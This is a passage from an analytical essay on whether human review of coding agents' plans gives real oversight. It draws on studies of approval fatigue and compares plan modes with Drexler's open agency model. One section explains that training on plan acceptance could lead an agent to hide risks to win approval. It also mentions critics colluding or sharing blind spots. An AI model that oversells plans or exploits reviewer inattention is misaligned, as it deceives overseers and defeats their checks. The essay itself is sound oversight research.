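which is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for someone who ignores the plan's quality. Averaging over the tasks in each group gives $0.87 - 0.86 = 0.01$. These participants trusted most plans, and a plan's quality made almost no difference.

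Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks from the ratings. The credit card plan was flawed but still led to a correct outcome 78% of the time. The clearest failure was the currency task, where the user wanted two transactions and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet 89% of the group trusted the plan.

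Letting people edit plans didn't reliably improve them. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, though one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." In the currency task, editing raised the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that had been right, and in the alarm task the share fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. The average quality of all plans fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

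For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan couldn't have caught this mistake, because the assistant made it while carrying out the plan. Letting people check each step as it happened raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very old, and its participants did invented errands for small bonuses. A developer who knows the project has more to lose and more knowledge to check the plan against. But a stronger model's flawed plan may be harder to tell from a good one. The result is best taken as a warning that people can trust a clear, well-organized plan whether or not it is right.

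### What approval rates show

The most relevant data on real use comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Similarly, 10 of Kumar and colleagues' 24 participants (42%) changed the first plan. Both results suggest that people often treat a plan as a draft to discuss.

A rejection in Claude Code can mean that the user just wants another version. If users rejected each version independently at this rate and always eventually approved one, they would see an average of $1/0.61 \approx 1.6$ versions. Anthropic didn't report how often users edit a plan before accepting it, or whether rejected plans were worse than accepted ones. People who plan before editing may also be unusually willing to give feedback. GitHub's *Copilot metrics now includes plan mode* (2026) announced that companies can track how much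 their developers use plan mode, but this doesn't measure how carefully they review plans.

Most commands that coding agents propose are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

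Anthropic used these results to argue for auto mode, whose classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. But that assumption doesn't easily explain the fall over the course of a session, which fits the idea that people stop reading. Anthropic could run the same test on plans by inserting a bad step and counting how many developers object. Without such a test, the 39% shows that users respond to plans, but not that they reject the bad ones.

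### How approval becomes routine

Other studies suggest that people pay little attention to permission prompts. In a survey of 16 agent users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

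Even developers who review an agent's code carefully often approve its actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Among developers who were aware of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved actions without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The answers are self-reported. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents.

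Reviewing plans could become routine in the same way. If one plan in 20 has a serious flaw, a developer who approves every plan unread will be right 95% of the time, and each success makes reading seem less necessary. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people were better at detecting a hidden defect right after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank once a correct interaction came in between. A developer who has just fixed a badly planned feature may read the next plan closely and skim the one after it.

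### One plan or many prompts

The best argument for plan review is that a plan gives people more of the information they need to judge than an approval prompt does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts are of the least informative kind, a raw command on a single line. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A developer who spent ten minutes on 60 such prompts would have ten seconds for each. In the same time, they could read a one-page plan and look up the mail function.

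A plan also addresses the problems that developers most often step in to correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% had intervened over a risky command. Permission prompts do little to prevent the more common problems, because an agent can do far more than the user wanted without running a forbidden command. Developers also seem to want a say in planning. Only 34% gave agents a high degree of autonomy in it, the lowest share for any activity, compared with 53% in testing.

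The main argument against relying on plan review is that one careless approval can affect everything that follows, especially when it also loosens the agent's permissions. A plan won't list every command, so the reviewer can't use it to catch the one that deletes a database. Anthropic's classifier shows that software is better suited to catching such commands. But the classifier can't supply a requirement that only the developer knows, such as that reset links should expire after an hour. The evidence favors focusing human attention on the plan and leaving most routine commands to software, though it doesn't show that people are good at finding a plan's flaws.

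People may review a plan better if the tool makes them think about it before they approve it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, which is another reason not to judge a review process by how much people like it.

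Showing people the assumptions may not be enough. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. An interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't establish that asking works better than showing. Both would be easy to try in a plan mode. For example, before approving the password-reset plan, the developer might have to answer "What does this plan assume about who can receive email?" instead of reading that the mail function already works.

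## Whether plan approval gives the separation of an open agency

A developer reviewing a plan usually sees only one, and the model that wrote it will also carry it out. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that separate parts of a system write plans and carry them out, with people choosing between the plans. If plan approval already separates these jobs, it has the safety advantages Drexler expected from the separation.

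### Separate roles in Drexler's model

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) contrasts two ways of organizing capable AI. A unitary agent makes plans internally, where people may be unable to read them, and carries them out itself. In an open agency, AI models propose several different plans, independent critics help people compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan as limited tasks with schedules and budgets. Other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler's example is a travel assistant that suggests trips, lets the traveler choose one, and then only makes the reservations.

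The pattern comes from human institutions. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes planning teams that produce alternatives, decision-makers who compare them, and operational units that carry out tasks within a defined scope and budget.

Much of the reasoning behind the model is in an earlier report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Drexler points out that engineers of complex systems often seek competing proposals, submit them to independent review and have a team try to break the result. These checks work only if the people or systems doing them are independent. Critics that share a planner's history and goals might go along with a bad plan, more easily when there are few of them. Drexler therefore recommends using many different critics, any one of which could expose a problem, and giving them no memory of earlier cases. In coding, similar critics are a problem even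 if they don't collude, because two copies of a model can overlook the same bug.

Drexler stresses that the open agency model describes roles, not the systems that fill them, and that one large AI model could in principle fill them all. So using the same AI model to plan and to act doesn't settle whether a coding agent is an open agency. That also depends on what each instance of the AI model knows, what it is allowed to do and who checks its work.

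### davidad's architecture

A proposal with a similar name is much more ambitious. A forum page called *Open Agency Architecture* credits it to both Drexler and the researcher known as davidad, but the detailed design is davidad's. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) describes a system meant to be powerful enough to end a period of acute risk from AI without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The design separates three activities: modeling the world and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. Before deployment, a program would have to prove limits on how badly the system could perform within the model.

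A small equivalent for password reset would be a mathematical model of the application and its users, with a proof that no link older than an hour can change a password. No plan mode described here does anything like this. Kiro's solver uses formal logic, but only to check whether the requirements contradict each other. Drexler's model is the fairer comparison for plan approval because it doesn't depend on proofs. In March 2024, davidad added a note that a later program, Safeguarded AI, had made most of the draft outdated.

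### The argument for plan approval

The case that plan approval gives an open agency's separation has four premises:

1. The user can understand the plan.
2. The user judges it independently of the model that wrote it.
3. The user has a real choice.
4. The agent then does only what the user approved.

If all four were true, a person would separate planning from acting, even if the same model did both. The hardest test is an ordinary session in which one model explores the code, writes the plan, makes the edits and reports on them in one conversation.

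Plans are in plain language, so a developer can usually understand them. Drexler also expects other components of an open agency to be able to act on the plan, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. An agent that keeps its planning conversation has less need to explain its plan. It can write "use the existing mail function" and remember which of two functions it meant, while the developer has to guess. Clearing the conversation at approval removes that memory, though the agent will still fill some gaps in the plan with habits from training.

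The developer's judgment is independent in that someone other than the plan's author makes the decision, but much of the evidence comes from that author. If the plan wrongly implies that the mail function reaches every user, the developer has to read the code to find out. In an open agency, critics would help catch such errors, but a typical plan mode has none.

The model may also have an incentive to oversell its plan, depending on how its developers trained it. Drexler distinguishes advice optimized to produce a result from advice optimized to produce a result if the client accepts it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan is worth 10 points if the user accepts it and nothing otherwise. Users accept it 60% of the time when the model describes its risks and 90% of the time when the model hides them. Training on results favors hiding the risks:

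$0.9 \times 10 = 9 \quad\text{compared with}\quad 0.6 \times 10 = 6$

Training on the value of accepted plans gives 10 either way, so the model gains nothing by hiding them. Laguna's developers mainly rewarded passing tests, so the model got no direct reward for winning a user's approval. A company that trained its agent on how often users accept plans would create that incentive. Drexler also warns that competition can favor systems whose advice is appealing but harmful.

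Most plan modes give the developer little choice. They present one plan, and if the developer asks for revisions, each new version comes from the same conversation. Drexler wants advisers to present sets of options with different costs, benefits and risks, because a single score can't always capture people's preferences.

One plan for password reset might store tokens in a new table. Another might put a digitally signed expiry time in the link itself, which needs no table but makes it harder to cancel a single link. A third might hand all logins to an outside service, which costs money but frees the application from handling passwords. A developer who sees only the first plan can judge whether it is good, but may not realize there were alternatives.

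The last premise is the weakest. Drexler says conventional tasks have limits on their purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. A plan may include such limits, but software seldom enforces them. Drexler also argues against merging reporting and auditing with the work, whereas a coding agent usually writes its own report.

### Separate planners and executors

OpenDev's Planner is a subagent that can't edit code and normally uses the same model as the main agent. It improves on the ordinary session by separating permission to plan from permission to act. The main agent also has to rely more on the written plan because it didn't do the exploring.

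The Planner doesn't add a critic, because only the user evaluates the plan. The main agent sets the Planner's task and then carries out the plan. Both use the same model, so if it tends to overlook unconfirmed addresses, it may do so both when planning and when executing. Drexler recommends a large and varied group for independent checks, but two copies of one model are close to the opposite.

Gemini CLI can use different models for planning and execution, which makes them less likely to share every blind spot. But an executor is a poor substitute for a critic, at least when it is instructed to follow the plan. Even a more capable executor may follow a weak plan, as GPT-6 Astra did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

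### Reviewers in fresh sessions

A user can get a critic by asking a model to review the plan in a new session, where it can't see the planner's reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this kind of review on material other than plans. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, three times each.

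The table gives each condition's F1 score, which is high only if reviews find many of the planted errors and report few other problems. The p-values compare each other condition with the fresh session and are adjusted for the three comparisons.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | F1 score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 28.6% | – |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 27.1% | 0.26 |
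| Subagent | The original request and the work | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the earlier review | 21.7% | 0.004 |

The fresh session significantly outperformed only a second review in the same session, so someone who wants a second review should probably start a new session for it. The experiment doesn't establish that a fresh session beats asking the agent to check its work once, or that it beats a subagent that knows the request.

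The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives, based on the first of the three runs. Song later found that in one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these were unedited model output and excluded the run. Including it would make all three differences significant, so the broader claim depends on unreliable data. Another problem is that the scoring program looked for Korean keywords, but the fresh sessions and subagents wrote their reviews in English, while the others wrote theirs in Korean.

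*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewers from other companies, for a total of 900 reviews. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1% when it saw only the work, not significantly different from Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, no better than Claude's single review in the original session. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, but these results give no reason to assume that a different model is a better critic.

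Combining reviewers looked more useful. In the first run, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found

$56 + 64 - 35 = 85$

or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions found 64 (42.7%), and this difference was significant ($p = 0.006$). The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, however, so the gain may come from having a stronger reviewer instead of a different one. Claude's first run was also by far its best. Across all three runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

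The reviewers also weren't fully independent. If finding an error had been independent for the two models, they would have found about 96 together:

$150 \times \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{56}{150}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{64}{150}\right)\right] \approx 96$

They found 85, perhaps because some errors are hard for any model to detect. Song cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models won't necessarily be more independent when they check each other's work.

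None of the reviewers examined a coding agent's plan. The tutorials are probably the closest comparison. On those, every condition with another company's model scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than every condition with Claude (17.4% to 24.5%). On code, Claude in a fresh session did best. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they are a reason to try a different model for reviewing plans in particular.

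About 9% of the outside models' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Such a reviewer might reject a good password-reset plan because it didn't recognize a library the plan used.

A reviewer that sees only the plan can find contradictions in it, but can't tell that the plan says 24 hours when the developer asked for one-hour links. GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the original request as without it, so giving a capable reviewer the request may do little harm. The planner's claims about its work, like those the coordinating agent added in Abdo and Brom's workflow, are better left out.

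### Several competing plans

A developer could also ask for three plans and choose one, but this gives a real choice only if the plans differ in ways that matter. Suppose each plan has a 30% chance of overlooking the unconfirmed addresses. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three plans overlook them is $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$. If all the plans come from one conversation and rely on the same misreading of the code, the chance is still 30%.

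It would help to use different models and to give each planner a different aim, such as changing as little code as possible or storing no new data. In an online discussion, Drexler argued that deliberate diversity "can almost guarantee" that AI systems fail to cooperate against their users. That claim concerns deception, but Song's results suggest that diversity protects less well against shared mistakes.

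More plans also mean more reading, so critics would have to narrow them down. Producing more plans also costs more. One commenter on Drexler's essay guessed that running groups of models this way would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware.

Another way to compare options is to build them. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* suggests that because agents are comparatively weak at high-level decisions but make execution easy, a user can sometimes have them explore every path instead of choosing one. A developer could then try three working reset pages, each in its own copy of the repository. This is close to the design process in Drexler's 2019 report, where a system generates many candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. The agent edits code before the user chooses, but only in copies that the user can throw away. The user must still make the choice, whereas in Oota and colleagues'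 search executor, which also tries several plans, a model picks the winner.

### An executor that sees only one task

Spec-driven tools already divide work into tasks, and a harness could give each task to a new agent with no other context. This fits Drexler's advice to give each system the information relevant to its task and leave out general circumstances. An agent told only to build the page for setting a new password has less reason to touch the newsletters, and the harness could restrict it to a few files.

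The same narrowness can hide problems. An agent told to "make the mail function accept unconfirmed addresses" might do so without learning that newsletters also use the function. Someone has to see how the tasks fit together, and an agent in that role has considerable power. Limiting the executors isn't enough if the agent that assigns their tasks can change the plan, as Abdo and Brom's coordinating agent did.

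### What each product feature supplies

The table compares features of existing tools with the roles in Drexler's model.

| Feature | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval in Claude Code | A human decision before the work | Competing plans, a critic, and limits tied to the plan |
| Clearing the planning conversation | An executor that works from the written plan | A different model, or any check on the plan |
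| OpenDev's Planner | Planning without the power to edit | A critic, and limits on the main agent |
| Gemini CLI's change of model | Different models for planning and execution | A critic, and a choice between plans |
| Spec Kit's analyze step | Criticism of the documents before coding | Assurance that the critic is independent |
| Kiro's task list | Smaller units of work | Enforced limits on each task |
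| Deny rules and sandboxes | Limits on what the agent can do | A connection to the approved plan |
| Consort | A frozen specification, and software that decides whether work passes | A choice between specifications |

A developer could combine several of these, for example by having a second model review the plan and then running the work in a sandbox. The biggest gap is competing plans, which none of the features provides, so the developer has to ask for them.

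### How much separation ordinary work needs

The best reply is that separation comes in degrees and ordinary programming doesn't need a full open agency. Drexler accepts that unitary agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks. He recommends the open agency for jobs that combine many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Adding password reset to a small application is much closer to a narrow task.

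For that kind of work, one human decision before any edit is a gain. The developer can change 24 hours to one hour in a few seconds, and if the plan turns out badly, they can restore the old code from the repository's history. Running three planners and two critics could easily cost more than fixing the mistakes they prevented.

People outside the product can also fill the missing roles. Another commenter on Drexler's essay asked what the open agency model adds beyond giving an organization AI tools. If a company has colleagues review the code and another team control deployment, it already has critics and limits on execution, so plan approval needs to supply only one part of the separation. A developer working alone has to get the other parts from the tool or do without them.

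The reply holds only if the work is bounded and reversible, and approving a plan doesn't ensure either. Restoring the old code won't recall an email or undo a token leak. An agent that can push to the main branch may also put a small mistake into production before anyone reviews it. A developer who can add only one more kind of separation should probably keep the agent away from live systems, because a bad plan is then much more likely to waste an afternoon than to destroy a database. A second reviewer and an alternative plan are easier to justify for a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting old user records.
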